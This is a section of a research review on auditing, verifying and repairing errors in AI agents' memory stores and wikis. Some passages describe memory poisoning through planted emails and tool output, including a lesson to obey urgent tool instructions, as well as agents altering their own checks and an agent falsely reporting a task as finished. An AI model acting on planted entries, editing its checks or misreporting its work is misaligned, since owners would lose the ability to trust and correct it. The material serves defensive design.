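Wikipedia relies on its many readers to notice errors. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of spotting and correcting an error, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 readers will do so. An agent that reads its own page 300 times doesn't get the same protection, because whatever made the error look right the first time will probably still make it look right.

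Reputation is also a weaker safeguard for agents. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) points out that many agents remember nothing between sessions, so an agent may not know it was penalized yesterday. A penalty therefore has to be a restriction that software enforces. An operator can also escape a bad reputation by creating a new account, which is easy to do. Even a good reputation can mislead, since an agent may keep its name and record after its owner replaces its model.

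A reviewer who makes different mistakes from the writer is the hardest safeguard to replace. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as judges are added. For example, if three independent reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third reviews add nothing. Real cases probably lie in between. Using different models should help, though models that learned from similar text may share some errors.

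Johnson reached a related conclusion in a companion survey, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), after screening 160 papers on online platforms, trust and groups of agents. Johnson proposes nine design considerations and argues that rules about contributors' conduct are not enough, because an agent can follow every procedure and still write something false. Without outside verification, Johnson argues, false knowledge will accumulate.

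The survey's warning goes a little too far. In the copying experiments with invented companies, the share of false records fell without any outside check in some stores that started with one false record in ten. But those stores already held true records on the same question. The warning does apply when an agent writes a false claim about something new, because the store has no records that contradict it.

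### An audit for one agent's wiki

In *Memory as Metabolism*, Miteski (2026) proposes rules for a personal wiki of the kind Karpathy described, so that new evidence can still change its established pages. Miteski uses two Wikipedia practices as a template: talk pages, where editors argue over disputed claims, and reviews in which editors re-examine prominent articles.

New entries first wait in a buffer. Periodically, perhaps every night, the agent compares them with each other and then with the wiki. A single entry that contradicts an important page goes into quarantine, but three that support each other may lead the agent to revise the page. Entries that many others depend on receive extra protection, which Miteski calls memory gravity. This protection is based on how central an entry is among the wiki's links and how much would break without it, not on whether the entry is true.

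The audit then tests whether the most protected entries deserve their protection. At most about once a month, the agent hides one of these entries and repeats questions it previously answered with that entry's help. If the answers get worse, the agent restores the entry. If they stay the same, it reduces the entry's protection, and if they improve, it archives the entry.

Wikipedia's reviewers can compare an article with its sources, but this audit only compares answers with and without an entry. Miteski acknowledges that it does not correct falsehoods as such. Suppose a page gives the wrong end date for a contract. With the page hidden, the agent replies "unknown" to ten questions that it previously answered with the wrong date. If the scoring rule rewards complete answers, this will count as a decline, so the audit will restore the wrong page and confirm its protection. Someone with the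 contract could score the answers properly, but they could also correct the page directly, without the audit.

Miteski expects false entries to lose standing when an agent acts on them and fails. That should work for a wrong server address, which fails immediately, but not for a wrong contract date that nobody needs until the contract has ended. Miteski also warns that several new entries may agree because they share a mistake. The rule against self-citation would help, because three notes that come from one email would count as one.

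When a newer model takes over the wiki, it may recognize errors that the old one missed, which gives a single agent something like a reviewer who makes different mistakes. Miteski proposes all of this without reporting an implementation, and offers four predictions for others to test. One is that groups of dissenting entries that build up over several rounds will measurably change the agent's later answers.

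### A vote among many agents

Johnson's protocol is for a knowledge base that many agents share. An agent proposes an entry, which becomes active if no other agent objects within a set time, such as three hours for ordinary topics and six for sensitive ones. An objection leads to a discussion, which reviewers may skip, and then a vote. If the vote is close, an arbiter checks whether the process was fair and decides the outcome. Trusted agents can later dispute an active entry, and a panel that excludes the original reviewers considers the dispute. The protocol also limits how many disputes an agent may start, a rule modeled on Wikipedia's three-revert rule.

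Each reviewer $i$ votes $v_i = +1$, $0$ or $-1$, and the votes count in proportion to the reviewers' weights $w_i$:

$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

In Johnson's simulation, an entry was accepted if its weighted votes totaled at least 0.6 and rejected if they totaled −0.3 or less. Suppose three reviewers with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 vote for an entry, and two with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 vote against it. A simple majority would accept the entry, but the weighted total is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the protocol rejects it.

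The weight combines an agent's own record with the trust that other agents place in it. The agent's own score is

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count good and bad outcomes and both start at 1. An agent whose vote matched the final decision eight times and differed twice scores 9/12, or 0.75. This measures agreement with the group, so a reviewer who correctly opposes a popular error loses influence, at least until a later dispute overturns the decision. Johnson admits that the argument for these scores is circular, because it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight.

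The simulation used 100 simple agents, not language models. Some voted honestly, while others approved everything, copied the highest-ranked reviewer or manipulated votes. They judged 1,000 entries per run, and Johnson ran each setting 30 times. The table shows the share of accepted entries that met the quality standard.

| Method | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
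| Without discussion | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hiding votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| One highly ranked agent decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |

The protocol also accepted at least 97% of the good entries, so it did not achieve these results by rejecting nearly everything. But almost one in five accepted entries still did not meet the standard, which Johnson calls stringent.

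Hiding the votes until everyone had voted helped most, adding more than eight percentage points in both settings. Johnson did not take this practice from Wikipedia's bot approvals or article discussions, where people normally see earlier comments before adding their own. The size of the benefit depends on how Johnson programmed the copying agents, so it may differ for language models. Still, hiding votes is easy and would be a sensible first step for anyone who uses several reviewers.

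The protocol takes its name from discussion, but discussion made no statistically significant difference. The simulation modeled it only as an increase in participants' accuracy, so it did not test whether language models can persuade each other of true or false claims.

Other parts remain untested. No simulated agent broke enough rules to receive a penalty, so removing penalties changed nothing. The simulation also left out arbitration and acceptance without objection, which is how Johnson expects most entries to be approved. Johnson argues that overly agreeable reviewers don't matter under this rule, because it requires no positive votes. But the rule treats silence as consent, so if all the reviewers are too agreeable, every entry gets through.

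Johnson also applied the voting rules to 1,670 notes from Community Notes, a program in which users of the social network X write and rate notes on posts. The protocol matched the program's decisions on 98.9% of notes, and a simple majority matched 99.1%. The protocol did better than the simple majority by 1.5 percentage points on notes with 5 to 15 ratings, which is only about three notes out of 198, and worse by 3.2 points on notes with more than 200 ratings. The comparison measures agreement with Community Notes rather than accuracy, and the raters were people rather than AI agents.

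Neither test covers the case in which honest reviewers all believe the same falsehood, because the simulation's honest agents voted according to each entry's true quality. Johnson acknowledges that reviewers running on the same model would share blind spots under any voting rules. The protocol lets any established agent take part, so reviewers may run on different models, but it does not require them to.

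## How should an entry be checked before it is stored?

An owner can limit what the agent may write, which can prevent some bad entries before anyone reads a draft. Wikipedia's treatment of bots suggests four limits: permission for one type of task, a trial, a cap on writes, and closer human review where an error would do the most damage. These limits are only proposals for agents, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

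### Permission to write

The case for limiting an agent to one type of task, such as updating server addresses, rests on Wikipedia's long experience, not on experiments. For agents, the closest evidence concerns what they may later do with an entry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), describes a test in which stored entries carried labels showing their authority. The agent took unauthorized actions in 16.9% of 350 paired cases without the labels and in none with them. It completed about 40% of the permitted tasks either way. Naming the source in ordinary prose helped less. With such labels, an email from a supplier could support the entry "the supplier asks for payment to a new account" without permitting the agent to pay.

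An agent can make trial edits on a copy of the store, whereas Wikipedia's bots make theirs on live pages. The owner could let the agent process 50 documents in the copy, test the old and new versions with the same questions, and keep the new one only if its answers are better. This proposal has the best evidence of the four, because falsification-gated updating, one of the two tested checks below, tries out each lesson in a temporary copy.

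A cap on writes should probably depend on how much people can check. At two minutes a page, reviewing the 10 to 15 pages that one new source may change takes 20 to 30 minutes. If the user has half an hour a day, the agent should process about one source a day, or the user must accept that nobody reads most of the changes. The evidence for a cap is indirect, because neither of the following results tests a limit on speed. Puzzle-solving agents kept their accuracy when they condensed 32 solutions at a time instead of one. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that an agent that stored every lesson improved at first and then got worse as its store grew, while one that stored lessons selectively did best with about 120 to 150 entries.

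Human reviewers could concentrate on entries that many later answers will use, much as Wikipedia is stricter with bots that have administrator rights. Suppose 50 of a store's 1,000 entries account for half of all retrievals. Checking those 50 would cover half of what the agent retrieves, with 5% of the work of checking every entry. Nobody knows in advance which entries these will be, so the software could require immediate review of standing rules that the agent reads every time, and review of any other entry after its twentieth retrieval.

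Reviewers also seem to work better with well-prepared material. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 people review software contributions made with AI. The reviewers identified the exact risk label in 37 of 38 tasks when they had a structured summary of risks and evidence, and in 15 of 37 without it. But finding the right label is easier than noticing a false statement, and the study did not test whether people review better when they see only important items.

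### Lessons that repeat the agent's own mistake

Some bad entries come from an agent's explanation of its own failure. Suppose an airline does not accept travel certificates as payment for booking changes, and the system refuses an agent's attempt to pay with one. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, still paying with a certificate. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error while acting and then endorses it in the lesson it stores.

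Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, has three steps:

1. Two agents that run on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third agent, on another model, compares the four records with the task's rules and the tools' responses. It drafts one to three lessons and states when each applies.
3. The first two agents separately review each draft against the same evidence. The system stores a lesson only if both approve.

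Only the agent that drafts the lesson is new to the task. The agents that acted review the lesson, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may keep their original misconceptions.

The researchers tested the method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They mainly compared it with ReasoningBank, an older method in which one model judges its own runs and draws lessons from them. The table shows success on tasks that the agents had not used for writing lessons. It also shows how often three people judged the stored lessons to be traps, without knowing which method had produced each one.

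| Method | Lessons that were traps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% |
| The agent reflects on one run of its own | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one run | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs compared | 11% | 81.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 5% | 85.1% |

Reflecting on a single run barely helped with new tasks. The trap rates come only from shop tasks that at least one run had failed, and the paper does not report how many lessons the three people judged.

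Most of the improvement in success came from the two steps before the review. On previously seen shop tasks, success was 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with the first two steps, and 88.6% with all three. Adding a similar two-vote review to the four-run version of ReasoningBank raised its success only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Comparing several runs before writing an entry seems to matter more than reviewing the entry afterward.

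The review made the store more accurate. In one pool of drafts, 80% were correct. Using only one reviewer would have raised this share to 90% or 92%, depending on the reviewer, and requiring both to approve raised it to 96.5%.

The errors that remain can do harm. Zhu and colleagues selected cases in which the agent retrieved a lesson known to be bad, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. Task success was 40%, 55% and 65% respectively. In these selected cases, correcting a bad lesson helped more than deleting it.

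The researchers froze the store before testing, so they did not measure what happens when the agent keeps adding to it. In that case, an old error could influence which new lessons the reviewers approve, because previously stored lessons appear in the same part of their input as the official rules.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Let $d$ be the share of drafts that are false, $c$ the share of false drafts that a reviewer stops, and $g$ the share of good drafts that the reviewer stops by mistake. The false share of what enters the store is

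$$\frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c) + (1-d)(1-g)}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are false, and a reviewer stops 80% of the false ones and 5% of the good ones. Then 20 false and 855 good entries get through, so 2.3% of the new entries are false. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the writer and stops only 40% of the false drafts, 60 get through and 6.6% of the new entries are false.

Suppose the first case also required approval from a second reviewer. If the second reviewer is equally good and errs independently, only 4 false entries get through and the false share drops to 0.5%. If it is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, 20 false entries still get through and the share stays at 2.3%. Those entries now have two approvals each, so they look better supported than before.

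Reviewers on different models do not necessarily err independently either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. They ran five small models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges, the judges provide about as much information as

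$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.206, the ten judges were worth about 3.5. Near-copies added even less. When the researchers trained the same model twice, changing only the random seed, including the second version raised the total by just 0.11 of a judge.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Each was right about 92% of the time. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority vote did slightly worse than the average single judge.

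*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from the same company and judges from different ones. Using another company's model as the reviewer is still sensible, but it may help less than people expect.

The two reviewers in Execute-Distill-Verify did much better. One missed 40% of the errors and the other 32%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 12.8% of errors, and the actual figure was 12%. Having the task's rules and the tools' responses to check against may have helped. But the percentages would fit a pool of only 125 drafts with 25 errors, where both reviewers missed the same three, so the result could easily be luck.

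A reviewer is most useful when it brings evidence the writer did not have or use. If a draft gives a contract's end date, the reviewer can open the contract, and a human reviewer may know that the supplier has since agreed to an extension. If a draft gives a command that restarts a server, the reviewer can run the command on a test machine. Comparing the draft with other entries in the store adds no outside evidence, which is why the consistency check in the copying experiments made mostly false stores worse.

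### Searching for cases where a lesson does harm

Tang and colleagues check lessons by running tests, in a method they call falsification-gated self-evolution. After each task, the agent proposes up to three lessons. Each has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how a program can check that result. The system then adds the lesson to a temporary copy of the agent's memory and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three kinds of tests:

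- Eight similar tasks show whether the lesson helps beyond the case it came from. The average gain is $G$.
- Sixteen tasks try to make it fail. They include borderline cases and tasks that look similar but call for something else. The share on which the score drops, or the expected result does not appear, is $P$.
- Sixteen tasks that the agent could already solve show whether the lesson does damage elsewhere. The average loss is $D$.

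Scores run from 0 to 1, and the system stores the lesson if

$$G \ge 0.03, \qquad P \le 0.05, \qquad D \le 0.01.$$

If the lesson helps but also does harm, and a narrower condition would exclude the harmful cases, the system rewrites the condition once and repeats the tests. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

One lesson from a calendar task was to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the score on similar tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 tests designed to break it, because the agent also followed it when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a changed reminder. Before storing the lesson, the system narrowed it to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The narrower version passed all 16 tests, though the gain fell to 7.6 points.

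In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that it would have stored if it had checked only for usefulness. These lessons failed 23% of the tests designed to break them.

The next table shows how the results changed when the researchers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. They called a stored lesson harmful if it lowered scores on tasks not used in the checks. AppWorld is the set of simulated phone apps.

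| Version | Stored lessons that did harm | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| No narrowing | 4.4% | 75.4% |
| No tests on tasks already solved | 8.1% | 76.9% |
| No tests on similar tasks | 8.2% | 74.9% |
| A language model judges, with no real tests | 9.4% | 74.1% |
| No search for harmful cases | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| Free-form lessons with no stated conditions | 11.3% | 72.9% |

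The language-model judge let through more than twice the share of harmful lessons that the real tests did. This is the most direct evidence here that running a test adds something beyond a model's assessment. The full method also beat ACE, a rival method that repeatedly revises a collection of advice. Using the same model, ACE completed 68.2% of the AppWorld tasks, and 7.9% of its updates did harm.

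The figure of 3.6% may be too optimistic. Tang and colleagues also report the rate of harmful updates for each of 14 sets of tasks. These rates range from 1.9% for school mathematics to 13.1% for questions about long conversations, and average about 7%. They do not explain how these rates fit with the lower figure. The two sets about long-term memory have the highest rates, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to check a store of personal facts.

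Sixteen tests is also a small sample. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the 5% limit requires the lesson to pass every test. Passing 16 random tests gives 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 17%, and it takes 59 passes in a row to lower that bound to 5%. The system chooses its tests to expose faults, so it should find more than a random selection would. When limited to about eight tests, targeted testing caught roughly twice as many bad lessons as random testing.

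The method works only if a program can check the result. It can test a lesson about booking flights in a simulator, but not a claim that a customer prefers phone calls. To check an entry like that, the reviewer needs the customer's own message.

### Entries that someone plants on purpose

The false entries discussed so far were honest mistakes, but an agent that reads emails and websites can also store text that an outsider wrote to mislead it. An ordinary relevance check may not help, because a planted entry can be relevant and even useful. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that a check should establish whether the source should be allowed to influence later work at all. Tang and colleagues illustrate why usefulness is a poor guide with a proposed lesson that told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. The lesson improved results on several test tasks, but it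 failed 5 of the 16 tests designed to break it, and no narrower condition made it safe.

Requiring support from several independent sources makes it harder to plant a bad entry. In one small experiment in Chen and colleagues' survey, such a rule blocked all 25 proposed skills that only one group of contributors supported. However, the experiment assumed that the system already knew which contributors belonged together, and a group could pretend to be several.

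Checks made when an entry is written may also become less effective over time. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an agent that acts on a planted entry will write new entries that agree with it, until the planted one no longer looks unusual and a check for unusual entries misses it. They also tested Hermes, an open-source agent framework with a security scanner. All 40 harmful items they introduced persisted because the scanner gave little protection on the route the agent uses to update itself.

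Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that rewrites its knowledge base can often change the checks as well. An owner can prevent this by denying the agent write access to the admission rules, the test questions and the raw layer.

### What the checks cost

Execute-Distill-Verify used 85% more tokens to build its store than reflection on a single run did. Agents with the finished store then used 21% fewer tokens per task than agents without memory, which offset some of the increase. Falsification-gated updating can need far more work, since running 40 tests with and without a lesson takes up to 80 runs, and one task may produce three lessons. That much testing is reasonable for a rule the agent will follow a thousand times, but not for a phone number.

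Checking also delays entries, which matters if a server moved an hour ago and the store still has the old address. An owner could label a new entry as unchecked and let the agent use it immediately, but not let the agent base other entries on it until someone has checked it. This limits how far an error can spread, though the agent might still act on the error in the meantime.

Stricter checks also reject good entries. In Execute-Distill-Verify, requiring both reviewers to approve a draft stopped about four more errors per 100 drafts than using the better reviewer alone, but it also stopped about five more correct lessons. That trade is worthwhile if a false lesson could make the agent delete a file and a lost one means one more search, but not if the store mostly holds low-stakes information such as restaurant tips.

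Human reviewers may start to approve drafts by habit. If 90% of drafts are good, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 90% of the time and leaves the false share at 10%. These approvals look the same in the log as careful ones. An owner can estimate how many errors a reviewer catches by occasionally adding ten drafts with known errors to the queue and removing them afterwards. If the reviewer stops only four, the catch rate is about 40%, and the false share of the store is probably closer to the 6.6% in the earlier example than to the 2.3%.

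## How can a stored error be found and undone?

Some false entries will pass any admission check, and some true ones will become false later. By the time someone notices a false entry, the agent may have based other entries on it, so deleting it may remove only part of the error.

### Why deleting the entry is not enough

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, let the software copy it into a summary, and then deleted the original record. A single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, while agents that had never received it never produced it. This is unsurprising, because the summary repeated the records word for word. But three models also reassembled the secret in 62–99% of cases when the store held only its three parts, in separate records, and the rule for joining them was public. Finding and deleting every copy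 of a false sentence can therefore leave the error in place.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the secret reduced recovery of it to zero. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the secret again did not eliminate recovery, because the old summary was still there.

Ordinary memory systems do not do this tracing. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them after a source had been deleted or corrected, or a tool's interface had changed, and found that between 70% and 94% of the affected entries stayed in use. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it also removes everything derived from the deleted message.

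### A reversal on four pages

Suppose an online shop's agent keeps a wiki. The returns policy gives customers 30 days, but the agent misread it as 60 and based three more pages on the mistake.

| Page | What it states | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| Returns summary | Customers have 60 days | Returns policy |
| Reply template | "You have 60 days to return your order" | Returns summary |
| Open returns | 1,200 orders can still come back | Returns summary and order log |
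| Staff guide | Customers have 60 days, and returned goods go to dock 3 | Reply template and warehouse manual |

A full reversal takes six steps:

1. Find the false page and its cause. An employee compares the summary with the policy and sees that the agent misread it. If the policy document itself were wrong, the owner would have to mark it as unusable, or the agent would rebuild the same error from it.
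2. Trace the descendant entries. The records lead from the summary to the template and the list of open returns, and from the template to the staff guide. A search for pages that cite the summary would miss the staff guide.
3. Withdraw all four pages from retrieval, but keep their text for inspection.
4. Rebuild them in order, starting with the summary. The staff guide comes last if it still relies on the template, though it would be safer to write it directly from the policy and the manual.
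5. Check each new page and return it to use only if it passes. If someone has lost the order log, the list of open returns stays withdrawn.
6. Deal with the consequences. The shop can write to customers who received the wrong reply. The owner should also withdraw records of tasks done under the 60-day rule, since an agent may relearn a deleted rule from them.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the method of Zhao and colleagues. Skipping the withdrawal cut the repair time roughly in half, but the agent could then use every outdated entry until the repair was finished.

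Rebuilding affected entries often fails. In tests on tool-using agents, the repair method restored 45% of the entries it could try to rebuild after a correction, and 22% after a deletion. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 49% and 25%. On a second set of tasks, the method restored 5% after a deletion. A correction replaces the false source, but a deletion may leave nothing to rebuild from. An owner should therefore expect to lose some useful pages.

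The method saves work by choosing which entries to rebuild. If entry $i$ has value $w_i$ and repair cost $c_i$, it picks the set that maximizes

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters, and every chosen entry must come with the repaired entries it depends on. Suppose $\lambda = 0.3$ and each repair costs 10. A template worth 1 scores −2 and a staff guide worth 6 scores +3. The template is not worth repairing by itself, but the guide needs it, and together they score +1, so the method repairs both.

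### Pages that are partly right, out of date or calculated

The staff guide is right about dock 3, and the warehouse manual supports it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to save correct content like this by keeping any descendant that also has a source the error did not touch. In 150 test cases where the faulty memories had already been identified, the agent's repaired answer was right 85% of the time. The best competing method, which let a language model judge what to repair, was right 77% of the time and used far more model calls. But when the agent used the repaired store again, the failure recurred in 27% of cases, compared with 12% for the competing method.

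One weakness of this rule is that it keeps a whole item if even one of its sources is sound. For example, the warehouse manual could be enough to keep the entire staff guide, including the sentence about 60 days. Checking the support for each claim separately would avoid this but take more work.

Outdated text can also be useful. The shop would need the old template to find out what it had promised customers in March. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, mark entries as active, needing verification, historical only or superseded, without changing their wording. Their system answered every question about the past correctly, while one that rewrote entries in place got 42% right. Tracing descendants also reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Each test case had only six memories, and people had supplied the links between them.

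The list of open returns raises another problem, because the agent has to calculate it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate noticing that such an entry is outdated from working out the new value. Let $m$ be the share of changed entries that a system fails to notice, $r$ the share of its rebuilt entries that are right, and $a$ the share that are right among those it missed. Its accuracy on changed entries is

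$$(1-m)\,r + m\,a.$$

With $m = 10\%$, $r = 90\%$ and $a = 10\%$, accuracy is 82%. If $r$ falls to 10%, accuracy also falls to 10%, the same as if the system had noticed nothing. Something similar happened when a simulated user changed the definition of "important contacts" and similar terms. A system that never noticed the change was right 7.5% of the time, while one that noticed almost every change and asked its model for new values was right 6.7% of the time.

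Four open-weight models correctly rebuilt at most 25% of the changed values that depended on such definitions, while a program that applied the definition exactly got at least 91% right. When one of the models wrote its own program, it closed more than two thirds of the gap after ordinary changes to the records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 92% without a program, but it had to read every relevant record, which took up to 44,000 tokens per value. The shop should therefore recount its open returns with a short program that reads the order log.

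### What a provenance record must hold

A stored error can be found and undone only if the software recorded where each page came from. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) defines three parts of such a record. Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts that justified a decision, not everything the agent retrieved. Execution provenance links each task to evidence that someone else can check, because the agent's report that it finished is not enough. Change provenance shows which decisions, tasks and checks depend on a particular version of a rule or fact.

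An agent's citations are sound when every record it cites is valid and applies to the case. In set terms, $C \subseteq G$, where $C$ is the set of cited records and $G$ is the set of valid records that apply. If the decision needs every record in $G$, the citations are complete when $G \subseteq C$ also holds. An agent can choose the right action even when its citations are neither sound nor complete.

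Salas built a system called MATRIX, which keeps these records in an append-only log, and compared it with simpler workflows:

- On five policy questions, each run three times, ordinary retrieval led to the right action all 15 times, but 6 of the runs cited a record that did not apply, such as a research note. A version of MATRIX that looked up policies only when the model signaled a need also got all 15 right, with no such citations. A version that always looked them up made two.
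- In a task with six obligations, the agent claimed to have finished one without the required evidence. The simpler workflow accepted the claim in all three runs, even after the model had reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open in all three.
- When a privacy rule changed, both systems ended up with current work. The simpler one redid all six tasks in each of three runs, 18 in total, while MATRIX redid only the affected one, for a total of 3.

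These are small tests that Salas wrote, and in the last one the system was told that the rule had changed. MATRIX had a rule for refusing to decide when required documents were missing. The rule worked perfectly on Salas's own cases, but on 30 new sets of documents it blocked all 7 complete ones as well as all 23 incomplete ones. Software can enforce a wrong rule about evidence without error, so owners should test such rules on cases that someone else has written.

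For an agent's wiki, a usable record would need to hold at least:

- the version of the entry, when the agent wrote it, and with which model and instructions;
- the exact version of every entry and document in the model's input at the time;
- the passage that supports each claim;
- for a calculated entry, the formula and the whole range of records it covers;
- later checks and changes of status, with reasons;
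- the actions the agent took on the strength of the entry.

Tracing an error requires a record of the agent's full input, because a page can influence the agent even if the agent does not cite it. A record of the supporting passages helps decide what may stay. These records are mainly for people and software that check the store, so they do not depend on how the agent reacts to them, unlike the origin labels that gave mixed results in the copying experiments.

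The range of records matters because an entry can cite only records that existed when the agent wrote it. For example, today's list of open returns cannot cite an order placed tomorrow, even though that order belongs in the list. Xu and colleagues found that tracking by citation missed 17% of changed entries after ordinary revisions and 32% after a change of definition, mostly for this reason. Some entries also become outdated without any record changing, such as when an order passes its 30th day.

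Losing a few links between entries can leave many affected entries in use, because one lost link can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are about what one would expect if finding a typical descendant depended on 19 links, since $1 - 0.99^{19} = 17.4\%$. If it depended on only three, losing 1% of the links would hide about 3% of descendants. This is another reason to write pages directly from the raw layer instead of from other pages.

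The software has to save the links as the agent writes. *Always-On Agents*, a survey, notes that summarizing can destroy the links that a later deletion would need to follow (2026). An owner who starts keeping records only after discovering an error may have to rebuild the whole wiki.

### The Error Book

The wiki system that Ming and colleagues built at Tencent checks its new pages after each batch of documents and logs any faults in a file called the Error Book. A language model works out the cause of each fault and writes a rule to prevent it, such as never linking to a page that is not in the index. The system adds the rules from all open entries to the instructions for writing later pages. Every ten batches, it rechecks the pages that had faults and closes the entries for faults that are gone.

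The table shows how common each type of fault was among those the system detected, across four wikis.

| Fault | Share of detected faults | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Links to pages that do not exist | 29–64% | Code |
| Badly formatted source references | 19–29% | Code |
| Facts the cited source does not support | 6–13% | Language model |
| Index that does not match the files | 2–11% | Code |
| Missing sections | 2–9% | Code |
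| Contradictions between pages | 2–7% | Checks on a sample of pages |
| Changes to pages the model had not selected | 2–4% | Code |

After every batch, code repairs simple faults such as broken links. A language model periodically handles missing pages, unsupported facts and contradictions. Without the Error Book, scores on the three main sets of questions fell by 3.4 to 4.0 F1 points. The comparison removed the rules and the repairs together, so it does not show which of them helped. It also scored only the answers and did not count how many false statements were left.

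The low share of unsupported facts is only mildly reassuring, because the table omits any faults the system missed. Ming and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to write the wikis and answer the questions, and they name no other model for checking or repairing pages, so GLM-5.1 seems to have checked its own pages. This matters little for broken links, which code can find reliably, but it matters more for misread sources.

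The agent also writes the Error Book and later relies on it. A wrong rule in it could affect every page the agent writes until the rule is closed, so a person should read new rules before the system uses them. The repairs apply to pages where a check finds a fault, and the paper describes no step for tracing other pages written from the faulty ones.

### Audits, test questions and logged reverts

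A random audit can find errors that nobody suspects. Someone picks entries at random and compares each with evidence outside the wiki, such as the original document or a person who knows the facts. If 2% of entries are false, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of containing at least one false entry, since $1 - 0.98^{149} \approx 0.95$. If 1% are false, a 95% chance requires a sample of 299.

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who catches only 40% of them must check 373 entries to have the same chance of finding an error when 2% of entries are false. A clean audit of 149 entries suggests a false share below about 2% only if the auditor catches nearly every error. An audit also gives a rough estimate of the false share. If it finds six errors in 149 entries, the estimate is 4%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8.5%.

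Fixed test questions take less work to repeat. The owner writes questions whose answers are known from sources outside the store, keeps them where the agent cannot read them, and asks them every week. Some should have answers that have recently changed. In one of the simulations by Xu and colleagues, after some records were deleted, a system that never withdrew old entries correctly answered 78% of questions about unchanged facts but only 9% of questions whose answers had changed. An average over all the questions could have hidden the low score.

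A sudden change in the score may also come from a fault in the test. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program recorded no recovered secrets for one model, although 77 of the model's 104 replies contained the secret. The program was looking for the answer in a different place from the one specified in the instructions. Someone should therefore read a few replies before trusting a score.

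Reverts can give an earlier warning if the software logs a reason for each one, because a count alone mixes corrections with routine updates. Whether the logged reason is "the policy changed on 1 May" or "the agent misread the policy", entries derived from the reverted one need checking. Only the second reason describes a mistake by the agent, and several such misreadings in one week would be a reason to examine how it reads documents.

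### When should the agent stop writing?

No experiment has established when an owner should stop an agent from writing, so any rule is partly a judgment about risk. It makes sense to stop the agent at once if a false entry has led to a harmful action, if provenance records are missing, or if two agents keep overwriting the same entry. A single error found in an audit is worth tracing, but stopping the agent every time would be excessive, because even if only 0.5% of entries are false, a sample of 149 contains at least one false entry about half the time.

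A higher threshold works better. Suppose the owner stops the agent when an audit of 149 entries finds at least seven errors. A store with 2% false entries would reach that threshold in about 3% of audits, and a store with 6% false entries would reach it in about 80%.

Anyone who relies on the store should be able to stop the agent from writing to it, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. Only the named operator should be able to let the agent write again, after finding the cause. The stop should remove the agent's permission to write, as an administrator's block does to a Wikipedia bot, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it.

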